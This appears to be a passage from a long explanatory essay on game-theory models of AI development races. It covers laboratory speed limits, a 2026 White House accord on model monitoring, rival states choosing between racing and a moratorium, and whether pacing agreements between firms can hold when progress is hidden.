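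More competitors make the race faster. Two laboratories would take 28 months at a 53% risk. Four or five would put the 95% of their computing power not used for safety research into capability research and finish in under 15 months at an 81% risk. In these calculations, each laboratory's own contribution to the hazard shrinks as others join. If it stays the same, laboratories may slow down when a new one enters, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan tried, from one laboratory to five.

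A cap on the research share is a poor way to use a limited delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a laboratory that stops capability research for the first 12 months, moves the computing power to safety research, and then follows the racing path a year late. The catastrophe probability falls to 15%, compared with 47% for a research cap that causes the same delay. Early systems are not very dangerous, so waiting at the start adds little exposure, and what the laboratory learns during the wait makes all later development safer. By month 17 of a race, pausing for another month would do more harm than good, because the system in use is already dangerous and there is little development left to make safer.

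The advantage of an early pause depends on whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Suppose half of this knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff period and safety research becomes three times as productive, much as Bostrom expects once researchers can study the real system. The best time to start the pause is then a little after month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

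### One laboratory slows down alone

If one laboratory alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research shares from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and Gan calculates that this drop is only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The rivals slow down a little because the careful laboratory has practically dropped out of the contest. Each rival now has nearly an even chance of winning, so another month's lead adds proportionally less to what it already expects.

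With these numbers in Gan's payoff formula, the careful laboratory's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, because it gives up almost all chance of winning the prize. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles.

A laboratory loses much less from milder restraint. If it cuts its research share to 10%, its rivals reduce theirs to 46%, and the catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 68%. The laboratory arrives almost ten months after its rivals, but its better chance of survival nearly makes up for its worse chance of winning, and its expected payoff falls by less than 3%. Few boards would consider a ten-month lag this minor, so they either think the danger is smaller than 75% or think a lead matters more than Gan assumes.

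How rivals respond also depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times B and speed up if it is less. Gan's prize is exactly three times B, so rivals do not react to a very small change. A careful laboratory therefore cannot be sure whether its restraint will lead rivals to slow down or speed up.

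### More safety work, shared findings

Requiring laboratories to do more safety research makes them race faster. If all three raise their safety share from 5% to 10%, they also raise their capability share from 50% to 59%, but the catastrophe probability still falls from 75% to 67.5%. If they raise the safety share to 25%, they put the other 75% into capability research, and the probability falls to 54%.

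With more safety knowledge, less danger remains, so another month of delay removes less of it. The prize is as attractive as before, so the laboratories speed up until a month of delay is again worth 8.3%. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 50% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 51% if the laboratories kept racing at the same pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 59%, and a third of the gain is lost.

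The size of this effect is doubtful, because the laboratories in the model earn nothing from customers until the takeoff period ends, so they can take computing power away from customers without losing revenue. Real companies need that revenue, which should limit how far they can speed up.

If every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all advance together. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears, and so does the hazard externality. If one of three laboratories does more research, it moves the shared frontier a third as far as if all three had done so. It gains a third of the time and adds a third of the hazard, so it compares V directly with r. The laboratories then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without enforcement.

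The developers in the model of Emery and colleagues reveal only how capable they are, whereas Gan's laboratories publish their methods. In practice, a company that delayed publication would keep a lead during the delay, and it could withhold its best ideas. Foreign developers would also read the findings. Gan models the danger as coming from AI systems with the wrong goals, which leaves out people who might use published methods to do harm. As an assumption, full publication therefore helps explain why laboratories race, but it would be a risky policy.

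### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the controls, and an independent board committee is to oversee them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce it in court. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

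Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Each company remains free to choose how much capability research it does, so it will still accept a month of delay only if that month removes at least 8.3% of cumulative hazard. The audits may lead companies to do more safety work. If they led every laboratory to raise its safety share to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% with a common speed limit as well. The signatories say that turning the four promises into law may make sense later. This would make the promises enforceable, but each company would still set its own pace.

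This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits can change how much safety work a laboratory does but cannot stop it from proceeding. The accord's signatories also promise to fix any problems the audits find. A company that kept this promise strictly might have to hold back a model for months, which would slow it down without any rule on speed. That would depend on standards the companies have agreed to write and meet, but the accord itself sets no standard that a model must pass.

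In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the later accord as a move away from such outside scrutiny. A speed limit that companies agreed among themselves would face a further obstacle, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

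### How much depends on the inputs

The racing pace is an assumption. Gan assumes that laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research and chooses κ to produce that result. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75% of the 8.3%, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If κ were half as large, laboratories would take 29 months to finish at a 49% risk, and if it were twice as large, they would finish in under 15 months at an 81% risk. The calculation is therefore not independent evidence of how fast competition makes laboratories go. The result for the common rule is more robust in this respect because it does not depend on κ or the prize.

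The effect of a common speed limit depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets the model's hazards and rate of safety progress using the 75% and 40% risks, which are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 40% is for a system of government risk limits, which Gan treats as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. If safety research were a quarter less productive than these figures imply, laboratories would race as fast as they could, with an 89% risk, while the common rule would reduce the risk to 7%. If safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

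Gan also assumes that safety research stays equally productive for the whole 69 months. By the end, it has reduced the hazard of the most capable systems about 80 times as much as it would have in an 18-month race. If researchers solve the easy problems first, as in Bostrom's schedule, research in the later years of the delay would achieve much less, so the 6% risk estimate is probably too low. Estimates for a delay of a year or two depend less on the assumption of constant productivity.

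The right length of the delay varies greatly with the danger at the start.

| Risk at the racing pace | Research share under a common rule | Takeoff period under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 25% | 0.72% | 48 months | 4% |
| 5% | about 25% | about 22 months | 4% |

The 5% row scales down all of Gan's hazards by the same proportion. As in the waiting rule, a higher starting risk mainly lengthens the delay and has little effect on the risk that remains. For someone who accepts the rest of the model, the best common rule adds about four months if they put the risk of a race at 5%, and more than four years if they put it at 75%.

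The contest also accounts for less of the gap between the race and the common rule when risks are lower. With a 25% starting risk, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, but the average over both orders is 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for more of it. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the 50% share. They would go faster than that even without a prize, because each bears so little of the danger it adds. The survey medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites are below this threshold, so Gan's explanation of the racing pace fails at the risk levels many AI researchers estimate.

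It also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. If such fast development carries the same 75% risk, each month spent with a powerful system is more dangerous, so a laboratory reduces its exposure by hurrying. For a nine-month takeoff period, a laboratory whose rivals put 50% into research would do better either to go as fast as possible or to slow down almost to a halt. This case is plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan cites for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months. The comparison between racing and a common rule still holds. With κ unchanged, laboratories in the nine-month case race through in seven months at a 77% risk, while a common rule would take 63 months at a 10% risk.

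The assumption that all danger ends with the takeoff period favours the race. It rests on the theory that the most capable AI, if still under control, can help make its successors safe. Just before the period ends, the hazard from using the system alone is 0.60 a month in a race, compared with less than 0.01 under the common speed limit. If the danger lasted even a few weeks longer, the race would look considerably worse.

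Customers do not appear in the laboratories' payoffs. Under the common rule, they would get about 95% of all computing power but would wait years for better models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates customers' losses under a different policy, in which laboratories spend a year entirely on safety research and then develop AI at the racing pace, with all remaining computing power still going to safety. Gan finds that customers would get no service for the first 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

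The model also leaves out people who die while waiting for better medicine. Adding mortality of 2.5% a year to Gan's discount rate raises the threshold for a common rule from 0.25% to about 0.46% a month. The takeoff period would then last between 55 and 69 months, so counting these deaths does not change the case for a long delay if the starting risk is 75%.

Foreign rivals matter more because the 69-month rule requires that nobody else overtake the three laboratories during more than four years of additional delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan therefore also calculates a version with at most 12 months of delay, which leaves a 47% risk. A longer delay would require the rival to slow down as well.

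## Two rival states choosing between a race and a moratorium

No country can make another slow its AI development, so the United States could stop while China continued, or the reverse. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence therefore think each state should race whatever the other does. Whether they are right depends first on whether a state whose rival has stopped would do better by racing than by stopping too.

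### Two games with the same choices

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, models two states that each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it wins, and if both do, each has an even chance of winning. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. Otherwise the winner takes something worth 1 from the loser, who gets −1.

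Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The table gives a state's expected payoff at two values of q.

| Catastrophe probability (q) | Own choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stop | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Race | +0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Stop | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Race | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At a 5% risk, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get −0.45, though both would have got 0 by stopping. At a 20% risk, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but stopping is the better reply to a rival that stops. There are now two equilibria, one where both states race and one where both stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a game of trust, because each state will stop only if it expects the other to do the same.

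The game changes from one to the other when q reaches 1/(1 + D), where D is the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning. This threshold is 10% if D is 9 and 1% if D is 99. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI agreements quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks that deterrence cannot work unless the risk is well above 50%. He points out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear AI think that building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A state that stopped would have nothing to retaliate with. But the threshold is 50% only if D is 1, meaning that a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

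The formula leaves out the harm of losing because a rival that has stopped cannot win, but that harm affects how much trust a state needs. With the 20% figures, a state does better by stopping if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will stop. If defeat were three times as bad as victory is good, that threshold would rise to 62%. A government that dreads defeat may therefore race even though it would prefer both states to stop.

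Under other beliefs, the two states' interests conflict less. If superintelligence brings large benefits to everyone, losing is less bad than winning is good. With a loss of 0.5 instead of 1, both states would rather race together than stop together at any risk below 2.7%, so neither has a reason to seek an agreement. One commenter added that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to avoid dying, which would raise the value of building it at all. But if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, a state might do best to stop even if its rival raced.

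### A moratorium between unequal states

In that model, the states are equally strong and a state that stops has no chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Dung is one of its seven authors. Two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

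Each state either pauses, which removes all the risk from its AI, or races, which leaves a 15% catastrophe probability if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction is often around 5% but who consider wider disasters more likely. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

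where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. A state that races against one that pauses gains as much as it would from an extra lead of 0.15. With σ at 0.1, this raises its chance from 50% to 82% if the states are level.

A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0, it doesn't matter who wins. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states. Write s for the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85. A mutual pause is an equilibrium if, for each state,

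C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × R − 1,

where R is the rival's chance of winning when both pause. For level states with W = 1, the threshold is about 1.6. The next table gives one case on each side of it.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

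When C is 1, a state that breaks a mutual pause raises its payoff from 0.50 to 0.57. It accepts a 12% chance of catastrophe (15% of the 82% of cases in which it wins) for a much better chance of victory. When C is 3, the same move lowers its payoff to 0.33, so neither state wants to break the pause. They may still end up racing, because a state that expects its rival to race gets −0.03 by racing and −0.19 by pausing. Pausing is the better choice against a racing rival only when C is above about 8.9.

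A C of 1.6 means that the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than foreign domination will easily accept this. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and should race.

The thresholds change when one state is ahead.

| Frontrunner's chance if both pause | Frontrunner joins a pause if C exceeds | Laggard joins a pause if C exceeds | Frontrunner pauses alone if C exceeds |
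|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

When two states are unequal, the weaker one is the obstacle to a moratorium because it has little to lose by breaking the pause. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning and C is 2. The frontrunner then pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this world "subversion". A laggard in this position has no reason to stop racing unless it gets a bigger share of the benefits.

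Sharing would also help evenly matched states. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas someone always builds it. σ is better understood as luck in the contest. Emery and colleagues measure the same quantity on a reversed scale, as decisiveness, so a higher σ means lower decisiveness.

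The moratorium in the model is also odd because somebody always wins. Both states pause, and afterwards one of them builds a perfectly safe superintelligence, with the same odds of winning as before. If the careful route still carried a 5% risk, and therefore a smaller speed penalty, the threshold for level states would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. A permanent ban would differ more, because a state that broke it would face no competitor. If life under the ban were worth 0.5 to each state, racing would have the higher expected value up to a C of 2.3. These changes make a moratorium harder to sustain than it is in the paper's model, but they don't overturn the result.

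Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing concern, but most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and polls mainly measure how likely people think a disaster is. The model fixes that likelihood at 15%, but it matters as much as cost. If racing carried only a 5% risk, level states would need a C of 2.9 before a mutual pause could last.

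The states also choose only once, whereas *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI as a series of interactions.

### The option to wait

Economists have a standard argument that uncertainty should slow a race down. Suppose a company can build a factory for 100, and the factory will turn out to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chances. Building it today gains 10 on average. If the company can learn the value by waiting a year, it will build only in the good case and gain 30 on average (ignoring interest). The further apart the two values are, the more the company gains by waiting. Investing now gives up the option to invest later.

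A rival can destroy the value of waiting. The company should build at once if there is more than a two-thirds chance that another firm will take the only suitable site during the year. Economists have found that both competitors may still hold back if there is enough uncertainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that AGI removes this restraint, because a state that waits loses everything if its rival succeeds and suffers just as much if its rival fails.

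Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is aligned and D the harm that each state suffers if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects

π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

and the other expects −(1 − π) × D. The harm is the same in both, which is the source of the cancellation effect mentioned earlier, so being first is better than being second whenever V exceeds I/π. But deploying leaves the first state better off than having no AGI at all only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D)/π. Between these two values is what the paper calls the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to lose by it.

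For example, suppose I is 1, π is 80% and D is 20. Being first is then better than being second if V exceeds 1.25. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds 6.25, or 11.25 for a planner who counts the harm to both states. If V is 4, the first state expects −1.8 and the second −4. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, places Washington and Beijing between the first two thresholds. It says that both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

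Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not attack survives. Its payoff from waiting is zero instead of −(1 − π) × D, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The argument is weak because it compares being first only with being second. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than −1.8. The suicide region is therefore a game of trust, in which both waiting is also an equilibrium. If each state has an even chance of being first when both go ahead, a state in the example should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to wait. The paper mentions a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. It argues that this model describes the time before a race, and that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is the default.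 That may be a fair description of the rival, but it is an assumption and does not follow from the cancellation.

The paper's claim that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race depends on which game the states are playing. Such a disaster might convince governments that D is larger, but D cancels out in the game behind that claim. In the game of trust, D still matters, and doubling it to 40 lowers the required chance that the rival will wait from 38% to 16%. A frightening accident could therefore make an agreement much easier to reach.

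Fear of disaster makes a state deploy sooner if it expects its rival to deploy anyway and thinks its own AI is safer, because going first then also reduces the expected danger. The paper calls this benefit the saviour premium, and it equals D times the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. In the example, a state that puts its own probability at 80% and its rival's at 75% would deploy first even if AGI had no other value. Both states can think their own AI is safer, in which case the state more worried about catastrophe hurries more.

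The paper proposes three ways to restore the value of waiting:

- A regulator could make whoever deploys first post a large sum and forfeit it if the system has no independent safety certificate. To match the planner's caution, the sum would have to be 2D, or 40 in the example, ten times what the AGI is worth. The paper concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still help. It is also unclear who could collect from a great power.
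- The winner could share the prize. In the example, the loser would need 44% of it to bring deployment into line with the planner's choice, and with equal shares nobody would gain by being first. A state that dominated the world could go back on its promise, so this works best where AGI brings wealth rather than total power.
- Reliable monitoring could show the leader that its rival is far from being able to deploy, and the leader could then afford to put safety first. The same monitoring would show a laggard that it was about to lose, which might push it into deploying an unfinished system.

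### The case for racing

The best argument for racing assumes that the rival will not stop. Suppose the rival has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it develops advanced AI alone, and a race between the two states raises the chance of catastrophe to 25%. Let a world shaped by one's own side have a value of 1, a catastrophe 0, and a world shaped by the rival u. A state that stops has an expected value of 0.85 × u, while a state that races with an even chance of winning has an expected value of 0.375 + 0.375 × u. Racing is better whenever u is below about 0.79, so a state would accept ten extra percentage points of catastrophe risk if it thought the rival's world would be more than about a fifth worse than its own.

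In a 2024 essay that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that a rival would not stop. He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that a state a few months behind might never catch up. He therefore considers a safety treaty fanciful, since breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

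A state can also use its lead to improve safety. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if both states race, the probability of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. If a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning pauses while the laggard races on, that probability falls to under 6%, because the frontrunner still wins 62% of the time and does so safely. For a state that is only level with its rival, pausing is worthwhile only if C is very high. Someone who trusts their own government to use a lead this way therefore has a reason to build one. The lead may not need to be enormous, since Gan finds that a year's pause at the start of the takeoff period removes most of the risk.

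Dung and his co-author Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they add another argument for it: slowing AI down would also slow safety research if researchers need very capable systems to make progress. This resembles Bostrom's case for hurrying towards AGI.

The first argument fails if the rival would stop, since both states would then do better by stopping together. The argument from a lead works only if the leader slows down when it has the most to gain by continuing and a rival is close behind. Racing also doesn't reliably produce a lead, because the other side usually speeds up too.

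### The case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's own interest even if it wins. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and stopping alone 0, and then correct these payoffs. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

Their first correction lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because winners face dangers that alignment would not remove. Someone might use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a rival might start a war to prevent its own defeat. Institutions might collapse under a series of shocks, or people might gradually hand control to machines to stay competitive. AI could also undermine nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines or leaving commanders only minutes to decide. A race leaves less time to develop laws and treaties that might contain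 these dangers.

A race also makes safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which achieves little if competition keeps developers from stopping when they find that it is. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it.

This leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff for racing alone (4) is still higher than the payoff for a joint moratorium (3). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the extra danger only when both states race, although much of it would exist if one raced alone. In the models above, the danger of racing alone turns the dilemma into a game of trust, so their argument is stronger than their first correction shows.

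Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because of their earlier doubts about a decisive strategic advantage. A state might need to be many steps ahead of its rival, and a laggard can steal the leader's model, learn from its outputs or sabotage its data centres. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to have reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, but only the top levels would protect them against a determined great power. This is a good reason to doubt that a victory would last. It also makes it less likely that a leader could slow down to work on safety, because it would lose its lead if its rival stole the model.

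Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate can work on safety together and are less likely to go to war. The payoffs are now ordered as in a trust game. The 5 is the least secure of the numbers, since it is right only if the cooperation works.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, so they leave the best argument for racing unanswered in that case. But they argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. They saw no race to AGI under way in July 2025, because governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models, though such evidence goes out of date quickly. A government can also discourage a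 rival from racing by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project, a strategy that its advocates call mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay a race but could end in missile strikes on data centres, and they remain undecided.

### Races against nobody

States have previously misjudged whether a rival was racing. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, describes two cases in which the United States raced against an opponent that was not racing. In one, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the Manhattan Project later cost up to 0.4% of American GDP a year. But Germany decided against a major effort of its own in June 1942. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the materials and workers for other weapons.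 Belfield thinks the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960. A secret estimate in 1961 put the number at four, compared with about forty American missiles. By then the United States was already building up its forces, and Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the missile race forward by about five years. The Soviet Union also misjudged the United States. It assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had ended the American one.

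Commenters objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb and waiting for proof might have had terrible results. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, but why they continued is a harder question. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning in 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he was the only scientist to leave for that reason. Another commenter said that two stories do not establish a general tendency to overestimate rivals. American officials underestimated the Soviets, for example, expecting their first bomb to take a decade when it took four years. Belfield accepts this and offers the cases as a warning to check estimates of a rival's progress.

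The comparison with AI holds only in part. Germany's bomb project was secret, whereas Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can test, so a strong competitor certainly exists. Companies also have commercial reasons to hurry, which the physicists at Los Alamos did not have. But a government could still be badly wrong about whether its rival's leaders are pursuing superintelligence whatever the risks or would stop if others did, and in a game of trust its choice depends on that belief.

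In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with level states and C at 3, a state that races because it wrongly believes its rival is racing loses 0.17, and one that pauses because it wrongly trusts its rival loses 0.16. At higher values of C, the first mistake causes the larger loss. It is also harder to discover, because a rival that sees the state racing may start to race too, which makes the mistaken belief look justified. Good intelligence about the other side is therefore valuable even to a state that would rather race.

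## Whether an agreement to go slowly can hold

In the models of rival states, each side chooses only once. Real rivals can watch each other, slow down, and speed up again if the other side cheats. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and model why coordination is hard when nobody can restart after stopping. Two months later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they let firms change speed whenever they like.

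| | *Racing to Ruin* (July) | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's choice | When to stop for good | How fast to go at every moment |
| Source of danger | Moving the frontier forward | Having systems that are ahead of safety |
| Safety progress | None | Steady, whatever the firms do |
| News about the rival | That it has stopped, after a random delay | Its released capabilities, after a fixed lag |
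| Reason for restraint | The rival will stop too | The rival will otherwise race |
| Doubts about the rival | It may be a type that never stops | None |

### Two firms that can change speed

The September model has three state variables, which are the capabilities of two firms and a safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely. Each firm advances at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and the threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This is state risk, because pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

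A firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Firms discount future profits at a rate r and ignore the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the values of pacing (both advancing at speed g) and racing, in years of current profit, are

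P = 1 / (r − g × (α − β)) and R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g) × (α − β), the profit growth firms give up by slowing down together.

This example uses illustrative values that do not come from the paper: g = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.8, r = 30% a year and λ = 15% a year. With these values, a year of racing multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 if its rival stands still, while a year of racing by the rival cuts the firm's profit by 55%. Pacing is worth 5 years of current profit, and racing is worth 4.

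Both firms prefer pacing, but that doesn't guarantee they will pace. Slowing down together costs each firm 10 percentage points of yearly profit growth, whereas slowing down alone costs it 50, which is (1 − g) × α. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two numbers divide hazards into three ranges. Below 10%, firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 10% and 50%, both pacing and racing are equilibria, as in the game of trust between states. Above 50%, pacing is an equilibrium, and a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even against a rival that always raced. In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, the rival keeps racing, so a firm with a small lead that slows down until the rival catches up ends up with 1.5% less than if it had raced.

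In this model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because it raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger, so they give up less by holding back. In Gan's model, by contrast, it made the three laboratories race faster.

These results assume that the firms start at the threshold. If they are already above it, they must first pause until safety catches up, and while they wait they face the hazard and their profits don't grow. In the illustration, two level firms would accept a wait of up to about 12 months. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both would race, so an agreement that is feasible today may not be feasible after another year of racing.

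### The gain from a secret head start

Companies have more capable models internally than the public can see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a capability and releasing it, during which a rival can't see it. In their model, each firm goes slowly as long as its rival appears to have done so, and races forever after the first sign of cheating. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

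A cheater that starts racing today is (1 − g) × L ahead of its rival when the rival notices. It keeps that lead, because neither firm can go faster than 1. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − exp(−a × L)) / a + exp(−a × L) / b,

where a = r + λ − α + β × g and b = r + λ − α + β. The first term is the profit the cheater makes while its rival's released models still reflect pacing, and the second is the profit from the open race that follows. With no lag, B equals R, the value of an ordinary race. Cooperation can therefore hold as long as

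B(L) − R ≤ P − R.

The left side is the gain from a secret head start, which grows with the lag. The right side is how much more restraint is worth than racing, which is one year of profit in the illustration.

| Detection lag | Cheater's lead when the rival notices | Gain from the head start, in years of profit | Can pacing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | Yes |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.41 | Yes |
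| 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.00 | Only just |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.73 | No |

(The lead is in months of full-speed progress.)

With a three-month lag, the cheater's profits in the open race are about 10% higher than if the firms had started level, too little to make up for losing the benefits of restraint. With a twelve-month lag, the profits are about 50% higher, so each firm would cheat and expect the other to cheat too.

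The longest lag that cooperation can survive depends greatly on the danger.

| Yearly hazard while racing | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 12% | 3 months |
| 15% | 7 months |
| 20% | 14 months |
| 30% | 30 months |
| 50% or more | Any lag |

Whether an agreement holds depends on how large the firms believe the hazard is, rather than on its actual size. Firms that think it is small will not keep an agreement even if they can see everything their rivals do. Faster safety progress also helps an agreement hold. At a 15% hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles the longest tolerable lag to 14 months.

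A short lag makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an independent evaluator based at the company. The case for such disclosure may be stronger than their model implies. They assume that an AI system poses no danger until its release, but they also cite an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If those risks are serious, a hidden race endangers people before anyone can respond.

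### When nobody can restart

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each advance at full speed until they decide to stop, and neither can resume after stopping. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both have stopped. The firms keep the profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outgrows the profits from further progress, the race always ends at or before a definite point. A firm whose equally advanced rival has just stopped can raise its profits by some percentage by going slightly further, but this exposes everything it has to the hazard. It should therefore stop once the hazard exceeds the percentage gain. At that point, either firm can stop first, knowing that the other will see it and do the same. Competition can still push the frontier past the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

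Delayed news weakens this reasoning. A firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival finds out. In the paper's main example, the hazard is 1 a year (a 63% chance of disaster within a year), if a unit of time is a year. The discount rate is 10%, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If both firms stop now, each gets 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74. Stopping first is better than an endless race if news takes less than

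(λ − α + β) / (r × α) = 15 years

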